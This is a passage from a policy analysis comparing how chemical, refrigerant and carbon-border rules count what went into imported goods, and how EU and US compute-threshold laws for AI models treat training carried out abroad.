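EPA's other main argument is that it would learn about articles anyway. Companies that make PFAS in the United States, or import them as chemicals, must report how their customers use them, including in articles. EPA considers these companies the most likely to have the information, and would use their reports to identify where it needs more.

This works when the chemical passes through a US company before it goes into a product. If a plant in Alabama makes a water repellent and sells it to a textile mill in North Carolina, the plant reports the use, and asking the mill's customers as well would add little. But a plant in China might sell the repellent to a mill in Vietnam, which uses it to treat cloth for coats that a US company imports. Neither the plant nor the mill has to report to EPA, because neither manufactures in the United States or imports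 into it. Under the 2023 rule, only the coat importer has to report. The proposal would remove that duty, so no company in the chain would have to report.

EPA could still learn something from US makers' reports. If they show that a certain PFAS goes into rainwear, EPA can guess that foreign rainwear may contain it too. But the reports would not show how much of it arrives in imported coats, or reveal a PFAS that only foreign mills use. They would help least with chemicals that the big producers have stopped making, such as the long-chain PFAS, even though imported goods were a large part of the reason for EPA's 2020 rule on them.

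EPA also proposes to exempt PFAS that are present as impurities, again because importers are unlikely to know about them. It believes that US companies probably make no PFAS as impurities, so any that are present must come from imported materials.

EPA answers that Congress asked for a complete inventory of mercury but not of PFAS, and that EPA can demand more information later if a particular decision requires it. Bergeson and colleagues doubt that EPA will do so soon. They point out that regulators depend on data, so if EPA has none on imported articles, its future PFAS rules are unlikely to focus on them.

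The cost to small businesses is a good reason to excuse many of them from searching records that go back to 2011, but a much weaker reason to excuse every importer, including large retailers with staff who manage suppliers. EPA could have limited the duty to large companies or to recent years. That would have removed much of the cost and still given the agency some information about foreign-made goods.

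### Whether EPA has the authority

EPA also proposes to conclude that it never had the power to require these reports. Congress ordered reporting by anyone who manufactured "a chemical substance that is a" PFAS, and EPA argues that a coat that contains a PFAS is not itself a PFAS. EPA rejected this argument in 2023 and defended the broad reading of "manufacture".

Bergeson and colleagues give two arguments against the new reading. First, TSCA's definition of a chemical substance excludes a few articles, such as firearms, which would be unnecessary if the definition already left out all articles. Second, Congress limited EPA's power over chemicals in some articles, such as replacement parts, which implies that EPA has power over chemicals in articles. An argument for the new reading is that the definition of "manufacture" does not contain the word "article".

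If EPA adopts both arguments, anyone who challenges the exemption in court will have to show both that EPA has the authority to require article importers to report and that it was wrong to excuse them. A later administration that wanted the data would first have to abandon the narrow reading of that authority.

The reading could also affect other parts of TSCA. Bergeson and colleagues suggest that someone could use it to argue that EPA should ignore imported articles when evaluating a chemical's risks, or that EPA cannot restrict their import. A ban like the one on PIP (3:1) would be easier to defend, because it applies to processing and distribution, and TSCA's definitions of both do mention articles.

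## Rules that count what is inside, or went into, imported goods

Lawmakers can choose to regulate articles more strictly, and sometimes they have. They have made importers account for the ingredients of a plastic, the gas sealed in an air conditioner, and the carbon dioxide a foreign steelworks released. The less of the regulated substance that remains in the product, the more such a rule depends on records from abroad.

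### Monomers in imported plastics

Article 6(3) of REACH requires importers of a polymer to register its monomers, or building blocks. Its thresholds, 2% of the polymer's weight and one tonne a year, apply to each monomer separately.

Suppose a company imports 40 tonnes of resin a year, made from three monomers that account for 82%, 17% and 1% of its weight. It must register the first monomer (32.8 tonnes) and the second (6.8 tonnes), but not the third (0.4 tonnes). If it imported 400 tonnes, the third monomer would come to 4 tonnes, but the company still would not have to register it because 1% is below the 2% threshold.

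The importer pays for the registration unless the foreign producer appoints an only representative. Monomers are easier to check than most production inputs, because a laboratory can tell from the polymer's structure which ones reacted to form it and in roughly what proportions.

Four companies challenged the duty in the English High Court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice as Case C-558/07. They were Erbslöh of Germany, Hercules of the United States, Lake Chemicals of the UK and SPCM of France, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *European Court Rules Monomers To Be Covered By REACh*. The High Court asked whether "monomer substances" meant monomers that had already reacted, according to the abstract on ECOLEX. Finished polymers usually contain only traces of unreacted monomer, so a duty limited to those traces would hardly ever have applied.

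The companies argued that registering reacted monomers was unduly difficult because suppliers outside the EU might not provide the information. They also objected that imposing the same duty on importers and EU manufacturers treated them unequally, since a manufacturer knows what it puts into its reactor and an importer may not know what went into the product.

In July 2009 the Court ruled against them on both points. It held that the duty covers reacted monomers and is a proportionate way to pursue the aims of REACH. On equal treatment, it reasoned that importers must have the same obligations as manufacturers, or similar ones that even out the costs, to ensure "genuine competition". According to Inside Energy & Environment, the Court took the same attitude in its 2015 ruling on complex objects, again putting health, the environment and industry's responsibility ahead of possible effects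 on international trade.

Competition is a stronger argument for this duty than safety. People who handle the finished plastic have little contact with the monomers bound into it. Workers at the foreign plant do have contact with them, but filing a dossier in Helsinki does not make that plant safer. Without the duty, however, polymers made abroad would avoid a cost that applies to polymers made in the EU.

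The same argument would justify counting the chemicals in finished goods, but Article 6(3) doesn't cover them. If the wholesaler's 250 tonnes of flooring contain 150 tonnes of PVC, making that PVC took about 150 tonnes of vinyl chloride, a monomer that causes cancer. A company importing the same PVC as pellets would have to register the vinyl chloride and provide the additional data required above 100 tonnes, but the flooring importer doesn't have to register any of it. Solvents that the foreign plant used and then removed don't have to be registered in either case, because they never became part of the polymer.

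### Refrigerant gas in imported air conditioners

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are strong greenhouse gases that carry heat in many air conditioners, heat pumps and refrigeration systems. Since 2015 the EU has set a yearly quota on the HFCs firms may put on its market, measured in tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Each tonne of an HFC counts as the number of tonnes of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a century.

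At first, the EU's quota on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) covered only gas sold in bulk. An Italian factory that filled air conditioners had to buy its refrigerant from a shrinking supply, while a factory in Thailand could fill the same model without any EU quota and ship it to Italy. Lawmakers had foreseen this. From 1 January 2017, *Pre-charging of equipment with hydrofluorocarbons*, an article of the EU's 2014 law on these gases, allowed firms to sell refrigeration equipment, air conditioners and heat pumps charged with HFCs only if the quota system accounted for the gas inside. *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024) replaced that law and extended the requirement to asthma inhalers from 2025.

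The Commission allocates quota to firms that produce HFCs or import them in bulk. Equipment importers receive no quota of their own and must obtain an authorisation from one of these firms. When a quota holder authorises an importer to bring in a certain amount, the law treats the holder as having sold that amount itself, so it has less quota left for gas in cylinders. Gas in foreign air conditioners and gas for EU factories therefore come out of the same limited total. A foreign manufacturer can also collect authorisations centrally and pass them on to the companies that import its products.

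The European Commission's *Information for importers of equipment containing fluorinated greenhouse gases on their obligations* (2016) gives the example of a shipment of 1,000 split air conditioners, each holding 1 kg of refrigerant. The calculation is:

**CO2 equivalent = number of units × tonnes of gas per unit × global warming potential**

The result depends heavily on the gas. R410A was for years a standard choice, and R32 is a weaker alternative.

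| 1,000 units with 1 kg of gas each | R410A | R32 |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming potential (CO2 = 1) | 2,088 | 675 |
| Quota needed, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 2,088 | 675 |
| EU fee for that quota, at €3 a tonne | €6,264 | €2,025 |
| Units a year at which an importer first needs quota cover | 5 | 15 |

The quota holder pays the fee to the EU and can charge the importer any price they agree on for the authorisation, so the importer may pay much more than the fee. The R410A column is now mainly of historical interest, because since January 2025 the EU has banned new split units of this size that contain such a strong greenhouse gas.

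Enforcement begins with the customs declaration, where the importer must enter the weight of the gas, its CO2 equivalent and the importer's registration number in the F-gas Portal, the Commission's database for the quota system. Before customs officers release the goods, they must check that the importer has quota or an authorisation to use it. The importer must also have a declaration of conformity that shows how the quota covers the gas. According to the European Commission, an independent auditor must verify the yearly report of any importer that reaches 1,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The R410A shipment, unlike the R32 shipment, would be large enough to need an audit.

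Refrigerant in imported air conditioners is unusually easy to count. An air conditioner has its own customs code, a label states the type and amount of refrigerant, and the manufacturer had to measure the gas to fill the unit. The importer can hardly argue that nobody in the supply chain knows what is inside. Customs officers who look for phthalates in shoes have none of these advantages, so the refrigerant scheme's success would not show that a quota on plasticisers could work as well.

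The supply of HFCs in the EU fell by 37% by weight between 2015 and 2019, and by 47% in CO2 equivalent. The average tonne supplied in 2019 therefore had a warming effect about 16% lower than in 2015, which suggests that firms were switching to weaker greenhouse gases as well as using less. The gap for imported equipment was closed in 2017, but the limit on bulk gas was also tightening during this period, so the fall is evidence for the quota system as a whole and doesn't show how much closing the gap contributed.

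Some imported gas still falls outside the quota. An importer does not need quota cover if the gas in its equipment totals less than 10 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, which is enough for 14 of the R32 units. As under REACH, splitting imports among several firms can keep each below the threshold. To address that risk when allocating quota, the European Union treats all companies with the same beneficial owner as one, but it did not write that rule for the 10-tonne exemption. HFCs in other products, such as foams and fire extinguishers, need an import licence and a yearly report but no quota.

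The quota also creates a problem for exporters. HFCs exported in bulk can be exempt, but HFCs exported inside equipment are not. Eurovent's *Joint industry letter on pre-charged equipment exports* criticized this treatment under the 2014 law. An EU factory that fills an air conditioner for a customer in Morocco uses up quota, while a factory in Turkey serving the same customer does not. This gives EU manufacturers a reason to move their export production abroad, even though the same rule protects them from imports at home.

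The 2024 regulation goes beyond what imports contain in one respect. Making some refrigerants creates trifluoromethane, a by-product that is itself a powerful greenhouse gas. Importers of the gases must show evidence at customs that the producer destroyed the by-product or recovered it for later use. The EU thus uses documents at its border to enforce a rule about what a foreign plant did. However, the list of papers that equipment importers must show at customs does not include this evidence.

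### The same air conditioners in the United States

The United States is also phasing down HFCs, under the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, but its quota doesn't cover HFCs inside equipment. Firms need allowances to produce HFCs or import them in bulk. According to EPA's *HFC Allocation Rule Importer Requirements Fact Sheet* (2024), the import requirement applies to bulk shipments of any size, even small cans, with a few exceptions. The definition of a bulk substance reproduced in *ACE Tips for Filing EPA HFCs* (2021) excludes gas inside a manufactured product such as an appliance, an aerosol can or a foam.

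An importer needs an allowance for the gas only if someone must transfer it to another container or piece of equipment before using it. Importing a small can for topping up a car's air conditioning therefore requires an allowance, while importing an aerosol duster with the same gas in it does not. If a company imports a tonne of R32 in cylinders to fill 1,000 air conditioners in Texas, it needs allowances for the whole tonne. If it imports the air conditioners already filled, it needs none.

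EPA later reduced this problem with a rule on the equipment itself. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Imports, Exports of Some Products Prohibited Under New EPA Rule*, the rule bans making, importing or installing certain equipment that uses HFCs with a high warming potential, across about 40 subsectors. Like an EU restriction, it limits which gas may arrive, but not how much. A company could import a million air conditioners containing a permitted gas without using any allowances, while a US factory would need allowances for every kilogram of gas it used, or have to buy the gas from a supplier that had them.

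### What the Montreal Protocol counts

The American approach follows the international treaty on these gases more closely than the European one. Governments signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone, and added HFCs in 2016. The treaty limits each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. The Council of the European Communities' *91/690/EEC* (1991) reproduces the treaty's amended definition of a controlled substance, which excludes chemicals inside manufactured products other than containers for transport or storage.

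A kilogram of refrigerant that a Chinese factory puts into an air conditioner therefore counts towards China's consumption, wherever the air conditioner ends up. If both countries belong to the treaty, the gas has already been counted once, so the import is not leakage for the world as a whole, though it looks like leakage to the country that buys it. The EU in effect counts the gas again, which still has a purpose because China's limit falls much more slowly than the EU's. Without the second count, a buyer could use China's slower schedule to get around the EU's faster one.

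Counting at the factory fails if the factory is in a country outside the treaty. Article 4 of the Protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members, and it treated three forms of import separately.

The simplest case was the chemical in bulk, which members had to stop importing from non-members. Members then drew up a list, Annex D, of products that contain the chemical, and agreed to ban imports of these from non-members too, although a member could opt out by objecting. The list in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* includes car air conditioners, refrigerators, freezers, dehumidifiers, ice machines and most aerosols. A customs officer can recognise these products and find out what is in them.

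The remaining category was products made with the chemical but not containing it. Electronics were an important example, because factories cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent that then evaporated. Article 4(4) required members to decide whether banning such goods was feasible. In 1992 they asked the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to study the question (UNEP, Decision IV/27). On 19 November 1993 (InforMEA, *Decision V/17*, 1993), they declared a ban or restriction "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the matter regularly (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision V/17*).

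The decision gives no reasons, but such a rule would have been hard to enforce. A radio whose circuit board was cleaned with CFCs is identical to one whose board was cleaned with soapy water. To tell them apart, a customs officer would have needed a certificate from the factory, which would by definition have been in a country outside the treaty, with no duty to inspect or report. The rule might also have covered almost anything containing electronics.

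The words "at this stage" left room for a different answer later, but the need for one lessened. Industrial countries had stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and every UN member state had joined the Protocol by 2009. The trade bans probably helped, because a country that stayed out risked losing customers for its refrigerators. But it is hard to separate the effect of the bans from that of the fund that helped poorer countries pay for the change, or of the substitutes that chemical companies had ready to sell.

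The question has now come up again for HFCs. From 1 January 2028, the European Union will ban trade in HFCs, and in products that contain or rely on them, with countries that have not accepted the treaty's rules on those gases. Such a country can be exempted if the treaty's members find that it fully complies and it has submitted its data. The Commission may also write rules for goods "produced using" HFCs but in which nobody can positively identify the gas. It must take account of any technical advice given to the treaty's members on how to recognise such goods, a problem the members could not solve in 1993.

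### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU now charges importers for carbon dioxide emitted in making goods such as steel, even though the gas leaves nothing behind in the steel itself. It does this through the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which it adopted in 2023 as Regulation 2023/956. CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They owe money on goods imported since 1 January 2026, although the EU did not plan to start selling the certificates they need until February 2027.

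The charge mirrors the EU's emissions trading system, in which a steelworks must hand over one allowance for each tonne of CO2 it emits. An importer of steel must instead hand over one certificate for each tonne that the foreign works emitted, at a price that follows the price of allowances. For a product made from other covered goods, the emissions per tonne are:

**E = (A + M) ÷ Q**

Here A is the plant's own emissions attributable to the product, M is the emissions already embedded in the covered materials the plant used, and Q is the number of tonnes it made. If a mill emits 1.6 million tonnes of CO2 to make a million tonnes of sheet, and producing the iron it bought emitted another 0.4 million, then E is 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of sheet. Without M, a producer could buy its dirtiest material from another company and declare only the clean final step.

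An importer can declare the plant's actual emissions if an accredited verifier confirms them, normally after visiting the plant. Otherwise it must use a default value. The Commission derives this from the average emissions for that product in the exporting country, increased for most goods by 10% in 2026, rising to 30% from 2028. If the Commission has no reliable data for a country, it uses figures from the most carbon-intensive exporters.

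The bill also reflects the free allowances that EU producers still receive. In 2026 an importer may deduct 97.5% of a benchmark for efficient production. The deduction will fall to zero by 2034, along with the free allowances. Suppose the benchmark for the steel sheet is 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, which makes the 2026 deduction 1.365 tonnes, and a certificate costs €75. An importer of 1,000 tonnes of steel that declares the actual 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne owes 635 certificates, or €47,625. If the country's average is 2.2 tonnes, the default value is 2.42, and an importer that uses it owes 1,055 certificates, or €79,125. In 2034, at the same certificate price, the importer declaring actual emissions would owe €150,000.

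The €31,500 difference is what the foreign mill's data are worth to the importer in this example. Under most chemical laws, an importer who doesn't know what went into a product reports nothing and pays nothing. Here an importer without the data pays more, so it has a reason to press the supplier for figures, and a mill that refuses may lose the sale to one that provides them. The same approach could work for other triggers that depend on a foreign producer's records, including one based on training compute.

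Default values also have a weakness, because the importers who use them will tend to be those whose suppliers emit more than the default assumes. A mill that emits 3 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel will prefer the default of 2.42, while a cleaner mill will prove its real figure. Raising the default further reduces this undercounting, but it also overcharges importers whose suppliers are clean and cannot afford a verifier.

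Small importers do not have to take part. The original law exempted only consignments worth up to €150. After complaints about paperwork, the EU replaced this in October 2025 with an exemption for anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, not including electricity and hydrogen, which do not qualify. The Commission estimated that this would exempt about 182,000 importers, or 90% of the total, while still covering more than 99% of the emissions. This is possible because a few large traders import most of the steel and cement. Consumer goods containing hazardous chemicals arrive through thousands of shops and wholesalers, so a similar threshold might miss a much larger share of them.

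Weight is a crude measure here, as it is in REACH. Fifty tonnes of blast-furnace steel may account for more than twice the emissions of fifty tonnes of cement, yet both importers are exempt. But the threshold applies to the combined weight of a firm's covered goods, and once a firm exceeds it, all the covered goods it has imported that year become chargeable.

Larger amounts of emissions go uncharged for other reasons. The charge on steel and aluminium covers emissions at the plant but not those from generating its electricity. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes around 14 or 15 megawatt-hours, so using coal power may emit well over 10 tonnes of CO2 that no importer pays for. The EU left these emissions out partly because many of its own smelters receive compensation for the carbon cost in their electricity bills. Exporters can also rearrange their sales. A company with one clean mill and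 one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and the dirty steel elsewhere without reducing its total emissions.

Importing finished products is the way around the charge that most resembles the one in REACH. Importers pay the charge on steel sheet but not on washing machines made from it, while EU washing-machine factories have to buy steel at a price that includes the cost of carbon. On 17 December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge from 2028 to about 180 products with a high steel or aluminium content, mostly machinery and other industrial goods but also some household appliances. The European Parliament and the Council had to approve the extension. Importers would pay the charge on the metal in a product but not on the emissions from assembling it.

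Even the longer list would have to stop somewhere, and goods just outside it would gain the advantage that washing machines have now. Emissions also become harder to calculate with each step downstream, because a machine may contain metal from a dozen mills. Meanwhile, the carbon cost becomes a smaller part of the price. At some point the leakage is too small to justify the paperwork. The Commission made much the same judgment about chemicals in 2003, but for carbon it began with the materials where the cost is greatest and is extending coverage from there.

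### What trade law allows

Any such rule must comply with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article III, a government may not treat an imported product less favourably than a "like" domestic one. Article I forbids it to favour one foreign country over another. Article XX permits exceptions, including for protecting health and conserving natural resources, provided they are not arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

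The rules on monomers and refrigerants fit this framework fairly well. EU polymer makers register the same monomers, EU air-conditioner makers need gas from the same quota, and the regulated substance is either in the product or chemically part of it. Importers may find compliance harder, but that does not by itself mean the rules treat their goods less favourably because they are foreign.

An older dispute over chemicals supports going further. In 1986 the United States taxed certain chemicals to pay for cleaning up hazardous waste, and it also taxed imported substances made from them. The tax on each import equaled the tax that would have been due on those chemicals if they had been sold in the United States. In 1987 a GATT panel upheld the tax on imports because it matched the domestic tax. The European Community had objected that production abroad caused no pollution in the United States,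 but the panel considered the purpose of the tax irrelevant. Under the American law, an importer that did not supply information could face a default rate based on the predominant method of production.

It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers carbon. The American tax applied to materials that went into the product, but the CO2 from a steelworks, which comes mostly from the coal it uses, does not become part of the steel. The EU's own producers also buy and trade allowances, and a panel might not regard that system as a tax. If steel made with coal and steel made with hydrogen are "like" products, charging more for one could count as less favourable treatment.

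Trade lawyers know this as the dispute over process and production methods. In 1991 a GATT panel considered a US ban on Mexican tuna caught with nets that killed dolphins. It found that Article III allowed a government to regulate tuna as a product, but not to treat it differently according to how it was caught. GATT members never adopted the report. The WTO's Appellate Body was more permissive in 1998, when it accepted that a US ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles could in principle fall under Article XX. But it faulted the United States for negotiating seriously with only some countries, and for insisting on essentially its own programme regardless of conditions elsewhere. The United States made the scheme more flexible, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

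The shrimp case makes it hard to argue that WTO law forbids every rule about foreign production. The harder question is whether a government applies such a rule fairly, and much of the carbon charge's design reflects that concern. Importers pay a price tied to what EU producers pay, the EU is withdrawing free allowances as the charge takes effect, and importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad.

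Some features are still open to challenge. An EU steelworks always pays on its own measured emissions, while a foreign one without verified data is charged on a national average plus a penalty. Because these averages differ, identical steel from two countries can face different charges. A country that cuts emissions through regulation rather than a carbon price gets no deduction, which resembles the American insistence on a single programme. The EU can reply that any mill may avoid the default by submitting its own data, and that lower emissions reduce the bill whatever caused them. The first reply is weaker, because verification may cost a small producer more than it saves.

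In May 2025, Russia took the first formal step in a WTO dispute over the carbon charge by requesting consultations. A final ruling may be hard to obtain because the Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

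## Which AI laws count training done abroad

The EU's carbon charge covers foreign steelworks because lawmakers applied it to imported steel. A compute threshold similarly measures training that may have taken place in a distant data centre, and whether foreign training counts depends on how lawmakers wrote the duty. They can attach it to the place of training, the developer, the company that supplies the computers, or the market where the developer offers the model. None of the main compute thresholds ties the duty only to the place of training, which would let a developer escape it by renting a data centre in another country.

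### The 2023 US executive order and the cloud proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, contained the first working compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. A company developing a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations had to report its training plans, its protection of the weights and its safety test results to the federal government. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

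The order did not settle whether training abroad counted. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regulations that would have covered US citizens and residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Californian developer would have had to report a model it trained in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company that trained the same model at home would not have, even if it planned to sell access to Americans.

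A separate proposal, from January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's order could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. They would also have had to pass on such reports from their foreign resellers. The department would have heard about a Chinese company renting American-owned servers in Singapore for this purpose, but not if the company rented from a Malaysian firm that had bought its own chips and didn't resell anyone else's cloud service.

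President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either proposal became final. A more recent order from his administration sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, the most advanced ones. It sets no compute figure and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

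### The EU AI Act follows the market

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of such models have extra duties. Under Article 2, the act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. The preamble mentions online access as one way to do this.

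The location of the data centre therefore makes no difference. Splitting the work between countries doesn't keep a developer under the threshold either, because the EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations in Malaysia and another 4 × 10^24 in Ireland has used 1.2 × 10^25 and is over the threshold.

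A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before it places the model on the market. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. Under REACH, appointing an only representative is optional. The foreign developer must itself notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

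Lawmakers explained why the law covers training done abroad in the part of the preamble on copyright. Any provider that places a model on the EU market needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model, so that no provider gains a competitive advantage in the EU from lower standards elsewhere. The Court of Justice used much the same reasoning in 2009, when it upheld the duty to register the monomers in imported plastics.

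It is less certain that the Commission can enforce the rules than that they apply. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model. It can demand documents and test the model itself, but it has no inspectors in a Malaysian data centre and relies on the developer for the number of operations used in training. A developer with customers and staff in Europe has good reason to report that number honestly, because it has more to lose than one that merely lets Europeans use its website.

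### Models that nobody outside the company can use

The EU's approach is hard to apply to a developer that never sells its model. If a company in Singapore trains a model that only its own staff there use, the company has not placed the model on the EU market in any ordinary sense.

The preamble complicates this by exempting models used purely for internal processes only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Read broadly, this might cover a company that uses its model to write the software it sells in Europe. But the article requires a model to be on the market, and on a narrow reading the preamble can't create a duty without that. The narrow reading seems safer for a company with no European operations.

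*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research by Pistillo finding that the act covers AI systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how to apply the duties in practice. But the 10^25 threshold applies to models, not to the AI systems in Pistillo's finding. The act does cover a system outside the EU if its output is used inside, but that rule doesn't mention general-purpose models.

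Under the market rule, training in the EU is also not enough to trigger these duties. A French developer that trains a model in France and sells it only in the United States has not placed it on the EU market. Unlike REACH, which covers production for export, the AI Act therefore gives such a developer no reason to move its training abroad.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package entered into force on 27 July.

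The main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of them changes the compute threshold or exempts foreign providers. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) still describes the act as applying globally to firms that place AI on the EU market. Ansari, writing in September, lists the 10^25 presumption as in force.

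The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for overseeing an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). An American or Chinese company that offers a chatbot built on its own model will therefore deal mainly with one office in Brussels. That should make supervision more consistent, but it doesn't extend the act to any more training done abroad.

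### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states set a threshold of 10^26 operations and place duties on the developer. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model.

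California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these larger developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A large developer can therefore have reporting duties in California for a model it has never released. SB 53 is stronger than the EU's market rule in this respect.

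The definition in SB 53 contains nothing about where the training took place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so they would gain nothing under the law by moving a training run to Texas or Norway.

It is harder to say whether the state laws cover foreign developers. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which would include every major developer in the world. Most companies will probably treat California's SB 53 that way, but its text has no such test. California courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A foreign developer with paying customers in Los Angeles has an obvious connection to California, but a court would probably not require quarterly summaries from one that uses its model only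 in Shenzhen.

New York's RAISE Act is clearer. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits it to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Any one of the three is enough. A developer that trains a model in Malaysia and sells access to New Yorkers has deployed it in New York. If the developer sells no access but its analysts use the model in a Manhattan office, the model is arguably operating in part in New York. The law does not apply if the developer trains and uses the model entirely abroad.

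Large developers will also need to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. For other breaches, such as failing to report an incident within 72 hours, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first breach and up to $3 million for each later one. Registration is already open, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

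Illinois followed with a similar law, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent auditor examine their risks and safeguards every year.

### One model under five rules

Suppose a company based outside the EU and the United States, with revenue above $500 million, trains a general-purpose model in Malaysia using 3 × 10^25 operations. In one version, it offers the model worldwide through an online service. In the other, only its own staff ever use the model, and all of them work outside the EU and the United States. The last column shows what would change if the company had used ten times as much compute.

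| Rule | What the duty attaches to | Offered online | Used only inside the company | With 3 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked 2025) | US developers, under the proposed regulations | No duty | No duty | Still no duty, because the developer is foreign |
| US cloud proposal (2024) | US cloud suppliers and their foreign resellers | No report | No report | A report in both versions, if the company rented from such a supplier and the model had the listed capabilities |
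| EU AI Act | The EU market | Systemic-risk duties and an EU representative | Probably no duty | No change |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | No duty | No duty | Duties likely if it is offered online, doubtful if it is internal |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, if the model has a link to New York | No duty | No duty | Duties if it is offered online, none if it is internal |

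A law has a gap at the border if it would cover a model trained at home but not the same model trained abroad. The American rules do not cover this model because, at 3 × 10^25 operations, it is below their threshold. They would not cover it even if a San Francisco company had trained it in Oregon.

A large Californian developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and used it only internally would have to send the state summaries of its risk assessments, even if all its chips were in Malaysia. The foreign company in the example probably would not have to do this for a model it used only internally. The difference depends on where the developer is and where its staff use the model, so a Californian company could not avoid this requirement simply by renting computers abroad.

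The cloud proposal would have narrowed this gap, at least for developers that rent machines from American companies. Without it, US authorities have no general system for finding out when a foreign company is training a very large model on American-owned machines.

### Why Chinese firms train in Southeast Asia

Offshore training is common enough that journalists have described several cases. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each carrying 15 hard drives that held 80 terabytes apiece. They planned to use the data, 4.8 petabytes in total, to train models on about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data centre there.

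That November the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Chinese companies typically leased capacity from non-Chinese operators. The same month, the *Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta owned by an Indonesian telecoms company. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a regional cloud company.

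A rough calculation shows how these clusters compare with the legal thresholds:

**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time in seconds**

A Blackwell B200 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 2,300 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight weeks and the American threshold of 10^26 in about a year and a half. A cluster of 36,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in under four days and the American one in about five weeks. Offshore clusters of these sizes can therefore train models that the thresholds are meant to cover, although the reports don't show how much compute any particular model used.

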